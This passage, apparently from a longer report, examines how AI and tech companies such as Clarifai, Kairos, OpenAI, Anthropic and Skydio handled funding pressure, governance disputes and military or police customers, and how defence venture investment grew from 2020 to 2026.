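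Zeiler was a little more guarded when he spoke to NPR. He said Clarifai would not build missiles, but he expected its technology to "make its way into autonomous weapons" through its work with the Pentagon and other contractors. He thought the United States had to keep up with countries such as China, which were already developing such weapons. Expecting the technology to be used in weapons is somewhat different from setting out to sell it for that purpose, but Zeiler would not rule out that use in either account.

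O'Sullivan resigned the day after the meeting. In her essay, she argues that recognition software always makes some mistakes, often more on darker skin, and that a system able to find a person in a video cannot tell whether the enemy has forced that person to help. Engineers working on Maven had no way to tell whether it was only a tool for counting objects, as the Pentagon maintained, or might become part of an autonomous weapon.

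Zeiler's point about accuracy does not address this objection. More accurate software may well spare civilians while a person still checks each target, but O'Sullivan feared that this check would be removed. Pentagon policy at the time required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase vague enough for the two men to interpret differently.

The protest had little chance of stopping the contract. Google's leaders had been divided over Maven, but at Clarifai the founder was firmly in favour, a director supported him publicly, and a separate office was hiring people who wanted to do the work.

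### Kairos refuses police customers

Brian Brackeen, who had managed projects at IBM and Apple, founded Kairos in 2012. The company made facial recognition software, at first for workplaces. Such software makes more mistakes on people who are underrepresented in its training images, often people with darker skin, and a false match in a police search can lead to a wrongful arrest. In June 2018 Brackeen, who is black, wrote in an opinion article that police use of the technology was "irresponsible and dangerous".

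Brackeen told Axios that Kairos had already turned down approaches from several police departments, the body-camera maker Axon and the CIA's venture capital arm (*CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"*, 2018). Axios pointed out that police would now buy from someone else, perhaps a company that cared less about bias. It also noted that Kairos was raising money and could use the attention. Brackeen said the timing was unrelated to the fundraising.

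His refusal was conditional. In court papers that the news site Moguldom quoted, he described a vow not to profit from sales to law enforcement until the software worked reliably on people of colour. A later chief executive could therefore announce that Kairos had solved the problem and sell to the police without openly breaking the promise.

### The dismissal

Kairos was short of money for most of this period. *Kairos founder fires back at alleged corporate coup leaders*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, summarises an open letter from Brackeen to shareholders. By late 2017, he wrote, the company was out of cash and was licensing almost half of its technology from others. The board agreed to raise money by selling digital tokens, a kind of cryptocurrency. The first sale raised $13 million, but Kairos had to return it because of problems with the legal documents. The cryptocurrency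 market had crashed by the time of the second sale.

The second sale raised about $6 million, though Brackeen had publicly spoken of $30 million. Kairos used the money to pay staff, buy a company that analysed facial expressions, and hire researchers in Singapore. It began to run out of money again in August 2018.

The board dismissed Brackeen on 28 September. He said he learned of it by voicemail the day he returned from meeting investors in Singapore, and that the directors had broken company rules by not inviting him to the meeting where they decided it. Melissa Doval, who had joined as a consultant in May and become chief financial officer in June, took over as interim chief executive.

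Kairos then sued Brackeen, alleging that he had charged the company at least $60,000 in personal expenses, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami-based facial recognition company Kairos sues outspoken former CEO* (2018). His termination letter also accused him of misleading investors about revenue and fundraising. Steve O'Hara, the chairman, warned investors that Kairos was "close to out of cash". Brackeen denied the allegations and said that nobody would fire the head of a $120 million company over such a sum. He conceded that between $3,500 and $4,500 of the disputed spending might fall into a grey area.

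In November Brackeen countersued for $10 million. He alleged that New World Angels, O'Hara's group of private investors, which had backed Kairos since 2014, wanted the highest possible short-term return. He also claimed that O'Hara had pressed him to break his vow not to sell to police, then set out to remove him when he refused. In Biometric Update's *Kairos founder alleges pressure to sell facial recognition to law enforcement*, O'Hara said he knew of no attempt to sell to law enforcement and that the company did not plan to do so before resolving any issues of bias and privacy.

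By their own accounts, the two men had almost the same policy. Both would wait until the software was fair, though they could have disagreed about when that was. Some circumstances support Brackeen's account. The company badly needed revenue, police forces had shown interest, and Doval declined in an October interview to commit to his position. But both parties agreed that Kairos was running out of money, and a board might replace a chief executive simply because his fundraising had fallen so far short. Biometric Update's summary of the open letter, written before the countersuit, does not mention police sales among Brackeen's grievances. He could still have faced the pressure he described, since a chairman worried about cash might want police contracts to bring it in.

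### The emergency share sale

In November 2018 Kairos offered its shareholders 43,366,780 new shares at $0.01153 each, to raise $500,019 for wages and other running costs. The price valued the company at $1.5 million, down from $120 million. One condition of the offer was a new board made up only of O'Hara, Doval and another director, Mike Gardner.

Shareholders approved the offering, according to ID Tech's *Ousted Kairos CEO Cites Philosophical Differences in Counter-Suit* (2018), and it sold out. Brackeen had found a fund willing to invest $3.5 million, but only if he returned as chief executive and the board resigned. He was trying to persuade enough other shareholders to force a vote on this, so he presumably did not hold a majority himself.

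Biometric Update reported that the sale reduced Brackeen's stake by 90 per cent. The published terms cannot account for this. At $0.01153 a share, $1.5 million corresponds to about 130.1 million shares, and it is unclear whether that valuation includes the new money. The table works out both possibilities for a founder who owns 40 per cent and buys none of the new shares. (The 40 per cent is only an example.)

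| | Shares before the sale | Shares after the sale | Founder's stake after the sale | Reduction in the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation excludes the new money | 130.1 million | 173.5 million | 30 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Valuation includes the new money | 86.7 million | 130.1 million | 26.7 per cent | 33 per cent |
| What a 90 per cent reduction would require | 4.8 million | 48.2 million | 4 per cent | 90 per cent |

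In the last row, all the existing shares would have been worth only about $56,000. The usual clause that gives early investors extra shares after a fall in price would not account for the difference either, even if it had covered every shareholder except Brackeen. The 90 per cent also does not match the fall in the company's valuation, which was almost 99 per cent.

If the reported figure is right, something else must have changed. Some investors may have had a harsher clause that reset their original purchase price to the new one. Lenders may have exchanged their loans for shares, or Kairos may have cancelled some of Brackeen's. Biometric Update gave no explanation. Even the smaller reductions in the table would have left him with fewer votes while he was trying to remove the board.

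### Settlement and return

Kairos found a larger investor in February 2019, when E. Jay Saunders, a former telecoms executive, put in $4 million and became executive chairman. O'Hara gave up the chair but stayed on the board. Doval, now the permanent chief executive, said in Biometric Update's *CEO reaffirms ethical commitments as Kairos secures $4 million* that the company did not plan to change its position on law enforcement. The Miami Herald's *After CEO shakeup, Miami tech company seeks new image* reported that the policy of avoiding police customers was still in force that month. Kairos had casinos and dating apps as clients and hoped to add property, tourism and financial companies.

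Five months after removing the founder, the new management had not taken up police work. This suggests that police sales were not the main purpose of the dismissal, but it is not decisive, because a police contract would have given Brackeen his best evidence while the countersuit was pending.

The two sides settled in May 2019 and dropped all their claims. In a joint statement, Kairos agreed to keep recognising Brackeen as its founder, and he remained a shareholder. The two sides did not publish the terms. The allegations of misused funds and of pressure to sell to the police never went to trial.

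Brackeen returned in March 2021 as chair of the company's scientific advisory board, to develop software that would detect and correct racial bias. He told Refresh Miami that the employees and directors involved in his removal had left and that the lawsuits had ended in his favour, though the joint statement names no winner. By then Kairos had about nine people, most of them in Singapore.

### Earlier promises and the need for cash

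Affectiva, a Boston company whose software reads emotions from faces, turned down a venture capital fund with CIA backing that was interested in investing. Rana el Kaliouby, one of the founders, and her colleagues thought hard about it and refused because they did not want to help anyone spy on people. They could keep to that decision because others were willing to fund the company. Affectiva raised $53 million from investors including the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and the advertising group WPP before Smart Eye bought it in 2021.

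Apple bought Xnor.ai, another start-up working on Maven, around the start of 2020 and ended the start-up's work on the project, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Apple had shown less interest in military sales than its large rivals and did not need the income.

Clarifai and Kairos had fewer choices. Neither the early decision at Clarifai nor Brackeen's vow seems to have existed in a form that an employee or a dismissed founder could enforce. When cash is short, each refused contract brings a company closer to missing its payroll, and whoever can pay quickly is in a strong position to set terms. At Clarifai the offer of money came from the military customer itself, so accepting it meant giving up what staff believed the company had decided. (Zeiler would dispute both the need for cash and the earlier decision.)

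Kairos's rescue money came from shareholders and then from Saunders, and there is no evidence that any of them asked the company to sell to police. The promise therefore outlasted the founder's time in charge, at least into 2019. An investor who wanted police customers could have made them a condition of the emergency funding, just as the November offering required a new board, and Kairos had so little cash left that it would have struggled to refuse.

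## OpenAI's turn to commercial revenue and the founding of Anthropic, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that no company or individual would control advanced AI. Within two years they had decided that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, and in 2019 they began raising money from investors. The disputes that followed determined who held power at OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic by the time the Pentagon became a customer, though none of them concerned military work.

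### The capped-profit company

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, because it has no owners to receive its profits. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investment and give employees a stake. The new company had about 100 staff and expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and recruitment. Investors and employees would receive profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

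OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million and whose share of the profits came to $1.5 billion would keep $1 billion, and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that it was down to single digits. In 2023, The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years.

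The cap on investors' returns did not affect what OpenAI sold or to whom. Other clauses mattered more for those decisions. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, so on paper the directors without stakes could overrule everyone who had one.

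### Microsoft and the first products

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its investments reached $13 billion by 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft could use the models in its own products. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and its licence excluded AGI. The nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. They could therefore deny their largest investor the most valuable future technology, but OpenAI could not easily have replaced Microsoft's computers.

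In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would concentrate on developing new technology, "not commercial products". Fifteen months later it began selling developers access to GPT-3, a model that writes text. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year. OpenAI, a research laboratory that had published much of its work, now had paying customers and product deadlines, so the change was a pivot in the strict sense.

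OpenAI's leaders sought capital because they believed that larger models needed it, and no investor seems to have forced the turn to commercial revenue on them. Altman also argued that releasing AI systems gradually would give the public time to adjust and show the company how people misused them. But once OpenAI had taken the money, it needed more to keep up with its rivals, and it could attract more only if investors believed in its products.

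### The group that left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. He, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. In a friendly announcement of his departure, OpenAI said he had always shared its goal of responsible AI, and that the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected the common assumption that the group had left in protest at the Microsoft deal. He said that he had worked on GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it, and that he did not object to selling products as such. He disagreed about how to do it and how seriously to take safety, and thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. He was blunter in 2025, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that people who work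 for leaders with insincere motives end up contributing to something bad.

In both accounts, Anthropic's founders wanted to run a laboratory in their own way, but OpenAI's version leaves out any loss of trust. Both accounts come from people with reputations to protect. The founders chose what Hirschman called exit, and their departure left OpenAI without some of the senior people most likely to challenge Altman over safety.

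Anthropic soon needed outside money, as OpenAI had in 2019, but its founders could set their own terms for taking it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), explains that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The company released its Claude models commercially in 2023 and took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

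### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as the board's chair and resigned the same day.

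More detailed reasons for Altman's dismissal came out slowly. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. In sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's later board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The crisis was therefore not a simple contest between safety and profit, but safety was still relevant because the directors could hardly supervise it if their chief executive misled them about it.

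Microsoft learned of the board's decision to remove Altman shortly before the public did. Neither the company nor the venture funds had a vote, but investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. Microsoft also had jobs for any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

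That offer made the staff's threat to leave much more serious. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever also signed the letter, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

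The employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, up from about $29 billion earlier in the year. The sale was now in doubt, and a mass move to Microsoft might have ended it.

The signatures alone don't show how much the sale mattered to employees. The letter criticized the directors' competence and did not mention the sale. Many employees admired Altman, and all of them had watched the board remove him without a proper explanation. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and had little interest in working for Microsoft.

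At OpenAI, nearly all the staff and the most important investors wanted the chief executive back, and their opponents were the directors whose job was to put the mission first. This differs from the common picture of investors pushing for revenue while staff defend the mission. The employees' shares gave them a financial interest close to the investors'. Microsoft's job offer also reversed the usual relation between exit and voice, because almost all the staff could credibly threaten to leave at once, which gave them more power than any petition at Google had.

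Altman and the board agreed on 21 November that he would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Thrive's purchase of employees' shares went ahead.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or its main supplier of computing power.

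### The safety departures of 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, followed within hours by Jan Leike. They had led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported that the team never received that share. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

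In July, The Washington Post reported that employees said OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A company spokeswoman acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff but said OpenAI had not cut corners. Both accounts may be accurate, because product deadlines can put pressure on safety work even if a model passes its tests.

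Vox reported in May that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, declined to sign, even though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, called the clause an embarrassment and removed it. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

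This protest had far fewer supporters than the campaign for Altman's return. OpenAI's shares kept rising in value, and safety researchers could easily find work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August.

### OpenAI's nonprofit after the restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees, Elon Musk and others objected, and in May 2025 the company said the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI finished the conversion that October, after 18 months of negotiations involving the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent. The restructuring also removed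 the cap on investors' returns.

The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Under the terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, but may also weigh shareholders' financial interests on other matters.

A government contract only sometimes raises a question of safety. If an agency wanted a model the committee considered too dangerous to release, the committee could refuse, but it has no general power over who buys a model it has already cleared. The foundation's directors could replace the company's board to stop a contract, but at the time of the restructuring almost all of them sat on both boards, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves.

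Removing the profit cap also benefited investors, whose returns could now grow without limit as OpenAI grew. The company kept raising money, and Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that this was not enough. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. In 2023 Anthropic gave a special class of shares to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and its share of the board was to grow into a majority. Since February 2026 it has had the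 right to elect four of seven, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions, but this gives them no veto. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing said the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees who disliked a government contract could advise against it or replace directors, but could not cancel it.

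The trustees might not know the terms of a government contract. Morley and colleagues write that trustees can request information from Anthropic, but that the company may withhold some of it to protect confidential customer information. A defence agency would be an obvious example of such a customer, and a classified contract would be even harder to examine. There is also no reason to expect the trustees to oppose military work. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees serving in October 2026, including Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on security.

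Critics doubted the trust's independence from the start, because a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this case while the exact threshold was still secret. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written after its author obtained the company's charter from Delaware, set out the thresholds but found that the main concerns remained. The lawyers defend the arrangement by saying that the trust was an experiment and that shareholders needed some protection if the trustees behaved badly.

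When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, a company belonging to seven of its founders gained a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can decide how to use it. The share elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and it lapses if the company holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Employees have a special class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

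Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, before a small dilution from extra shares. Neither can vote on general matters, but both have supplied computing power as well as money. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic's choice of customers, but Microsoft's part in OpenAI's crisis shows that an investor can matter a great deal without voting.

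| Body | What it can do | Could it stop a government contract? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove all the company's directors | Only through the directors it chooses |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Stop the release of a model | Only if the contract needed a release it considered unsafe |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Only through the directors it chooses |
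| Anthropic's founders, through their special share | Elect three directors and decide most shareholder votes | Not by that vote, though Dario Amodei can refuse a contract as chief executive |
| Amazon and Google, as Anthropic shareholders | Receive a share of profits | No |

At both companies, then, the chief executive and the board decide whether to sign a government contract. The special bodies can change who decides, but doing so is slower and more disruptive than approving or refusing a sale.

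### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He left the board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI the following year. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used money given for a charitable purpose for another purpose. Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft return as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit.

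Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company and left the nonprofit as a "shell". They said that after the $10 billion Microsoft deal of 2023, OpenAI abandoned safety and openness to enrich investors and insiders. OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit arm himself, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor.

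Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued. She called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She thought the founders' emails were suggestive but not enough to justify an injunction, and that some evidence implied Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

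The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case. The jurors answered questions only about timing, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission. Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had settled a question of fact.

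The evidence from the case is more useful than the verdict for understanding how OpenAI changed. By 2017 its founders, including Musk, were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, but they fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted control, and in a September email Sutskever told him that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had registered a for-profit version of the company that year.

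In private notes from 2017, which the court unsealed in January 2026, Brockman wondered what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if the founders turned it into a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. Brockman's interest in becoming rich undermines any account in which outside investors alone brought the profit motive to OpenAI, though it does not show that he cared nothing for the mission. The founders were already arguing about ownership in 2017, two years before Microsoft invested its first $1 billion.

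## Defence investment and the companies that changed customers, 2020 to 2026

In 2018, when Clarifai and Kairos were short of money or large customers, venture capital funds rarely invested in companies that sold to armies. By 2026 many funds were competing to invest in such companies. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for industrial policy, said the department had once invited investors into the sector and they "all said no", apart from "maybe Palantir". Now "they want in the front door", he said (The Washington Times, 2026).

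### Why investors stayed away

Venture capital developed in close connection with the American military. Some of the earliest funds, in the 1940s, backed inventions for soldiers, and a Lockheed missile business was Silicon Valley's largest employer until the 1990s. Investors then lost interest in defence for about three decades. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, explains that civilian software offered far higher returns, while a few large contractors dominated military sales. Many funds also saw weapons as a moral and reputational risk.

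The large contractors' dominance dates from the end of the Cold War. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told defence executives at a dinner to expect deep and lasting cuts. Two decades of mergers reduced dozens of companies to five, which now receive about a third of the Defense Department's contract money, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*.

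A venture fund typically has about ten years to return its investors' money. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns. A fund therefore looks for companies that might be worth 50 or 100 times what it paid. A start-up that could sell only to the Pentagon seemed unlikely to grow that much, because one buyer set its prices, its schedule and the size of its market.

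The Pentagon also bought slowly. It might pay for a prototype, declare it a success and then take years to order the product in quantity, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". Start-ups usually raise money every 12 to 18 months, so they can run out of cash while they wait. Suppose a company has $15 million and spends $1 million a month. If the production contract takes two years to arrive, the company must raise another $9 million while it has almost nothing to sell, and it may have to sell shares at a lower price than in its previous funding round.

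Even Palantir, which had received about $2 million early on from the CIA's venture capital arm, had to sue the Army in 2016 to win a contract. It relied on a 1990s law that required the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own. As late as April 2022, *Reboot the Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (Pickett, 2022) predicted that the best venture firms would soon give up on the federal market. Almost all the defence start-ups they had backed were stuck in the "valley of death" between prototype and production contract, and Palantir's 2020 stock-market listing was the only major one in recent years.

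### What changed their minds

Pickett's prediction was wrong, partly because Palantir did so well after its listing. By July 2025 its market value was about 118 times its annual revenue. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, gave investors a second example of success. Private investors valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion a year later. Aaron Jacobson, a partner at the venture firm NEA, told Fortune (2026) that 10 or 15 years earlier it had been "really hard to get confidence" that such companies would succeed.

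The Pentagon had meanwhile changed how it bought technology. In 2015 it opened an office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, near Google's headquarters to sign contracts in months instead of years. Lauren Dailey, who worked there, later explained that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" in Silicon Valley, so it could not dictate terms as it did to shipbuilders. The office relied heavily on "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many procurement rules. The Pentagon had traditionally used them for research and prototypes, but Dailey noticed that Congress had just allowed it to move a successful prototype into production without another competition.

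The department made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon procurement, encouraged their use in some cases but told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they were a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Government auditors have found several times that the department does not keep reliable records of the awards.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave investors evidence that cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting worked in combat. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights, a firm that tracks start-up funding, told Defense News (2026) that the war had fundamentally changed how venture capitalists saw defence. He said mainstream funds had dropped their ethical objections and now described defence investments as support for democratic values.

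### How much they invested

Estimates of defence investment differ widely because analysts disagree about what counts as a defence company. The data firm PitchBook uses a broad definition that includes companies with mainly civilian customers, such as some makers of computer chips and satellites. Javaheri's *Vertical Snapshot* (2025) gives PitchBook's worldwide figures up to June 2025. Crunchbase, another data firm, counts only companies in its military, national security and law enforcement categories. CryptoRank's *Sector Snapshot* (2026) reproduces Crunchbase's totals.

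| Year | PitchBook, broad definition | Crunchbase, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.9 billion | Not given |
| 2020 | $20.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2021 | $50.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2022 | $34.1 billion | Between about $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion |
| 2023 | $28.1 billion | Between about $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion |
| 2024 | $37.9 billion | Between about $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion |
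| 2025 | $28.4 billion in the first half | $9.6 billion |
| 2026 | Not given | $14.6 billion in the first five months |

PitchBook later gave Defense News a much lower figure for 2024, $27.2 billion, and a record $49.1 billion for 2025. These figures don't fit the table, where the 2021 total is higher than that record, so PitchBook must have revised its data or its definition. CB Insights put the 2025 total at $17.9 billion, and Struta (2026), using S&P Global data, put it at $29 billion. All these sources found that investment rose sharply that year.

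The war in Ukraine probably doesn't explain the whole change. Neither count rose above its 2021 level, from the year before the invasion, in 2022 or 2023. Venture capital of every kind was shrinking at the time, which may have hidden some of the war's effect. The large increase came in 2025, when military budgets were growing, investors were already investing heavily in AI, and a new US administration was promising to buy faster from start-ups.

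A few companies received most of the money. Two makers of autonomous military vehicles, Shield AI and Saronic, raised $2 billion and $1.75 billion in March 2026, and Anduril raised $5 billion in May. Those three rounds made up 60 per cent of Crunchbase's total for the first five months of the year.

The Pentagon itself spent much less on these companies. Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) quotes an analysis finding that the 100 leading privately backed defence companies received only 0.5 per cent of the department's contract obligations in the previous year. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026) puts federal obligations to investor-backed security companies at $4.3 billion, up 22 per cent but still less than Anduril raised in one round. Investors were mostly paying for contracts they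 expected the government to sign later.

### The investors' case

Defence appeals to investors because the US defence budget is close to $1 trillion and a supplier that gets from a prototype to a production contract may keep its customer for decades. Investors also hope that start-ups can undercut the old contractors. Cadenazzi claimed that some of the start-ups' products cost a tenth or even a hundredth as much, which would benefit taxpayers as well as shareholders if he is right.

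The patriotic argument is just as prominent. In *Why Are We Here?*, published in January, Horowitz (2026) announced that his venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $15 billion. He wrote that the United States had given more people a chance in life than any other country, and that if it lost its lead in technology, it would also lose economically and militarily, which would harm the whole world. He therefore wanted the government to adopt new technology "to defend and advance American interests". Trae Stephens, a founder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, argues that investing responsibly in defence helps deter unnecessary wars.

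Horowitz's fund for companies that serve the national interest, called American Dynamism, received $1.176 billion, just under 8 per cent of the new money. The rest went to funds for apps, healthcare, computing infrastructure and other areas. This suggests that the firm still expected most of its profits to come from elsewhere, though it does not make the patriotism insincere. Venture partners commonly keep 20 to 30 per cent of a fund's gains, so when defence companies are rising in value, it is hard to tell how much of an investor's enthusiasm is for the country and how much is for the return.

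Schwarz doubts that venture capital suits the military, because funds need companies to grow very quickly, which rewards founders for promising too much. Funds also lobby to change procurement rules that slow them down. Overpromising is more dangerous with weapons than with consumer apps, because a failed weapon can kill the wrong people. Investors can reply that the old system also produced late and expensive weapons, and that delays harm soldiers. Some people in the industry share the worry about inflated promises. *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that some young defence companies were raising money at 50 times their revenue, and quoted Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, as saying in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble".

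Investors are now enthusiastic about defence, so a founder who refuses military work may be turning down investment as well as contracts. In 2018 a founder who wanted such work might have had to persuade reluctant funds. But most of the money has gone to companies such as Anduril and Saronic, whose founders planned to serve the military from the start and whose employees knew this when they applied. Disputes are more likely at companies that change customers after people have joined.

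### Skydio leaves its consumers

Skydio, a Californian drone maker, switched from consumers to business and government customers. The Skydio 2, launched in 2019, used AI to fly around obstacles while it followed and filmed its owner on a bicycle or a ski slope. In 2020, as it began to court businesses and government agencies, Skydio denied that it was leaving the consumer market, but it stopped selling to consumers on 10 August 2023. Daleo's *Skydio Just Shuttered Its Consumer Drone Business* described that business as the largest of its kind in the United States.

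In *Skydio to Sunset Consumer Drone Offerings*, a message to customers, co-founder and chief executive Adam Bry explained why Skydio was ending its consumer drone offerings. More than 1,500 businesses and public bodies were using Skydio's drones to inspect equipment, find missing children and protect troops. Bry wrote that the effect of this work had become so compelling that it required the company's "full focus and attention". Skydio would continue to repair existing consumer drones and update their software.

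Bry did not mention DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the US and global consumer markets. DJI made far more drones than Skydio and sold a wide range of models, some for a few hundred dollars. Skydio's drone was better at avoiding trees, but many hobbyists mainly wanted a good camera at a low price. Hobbyists also buy a drone once and may keep it for years, whereas Skydio's business and public-sector customers paid through subscriptions that brought in money every year.

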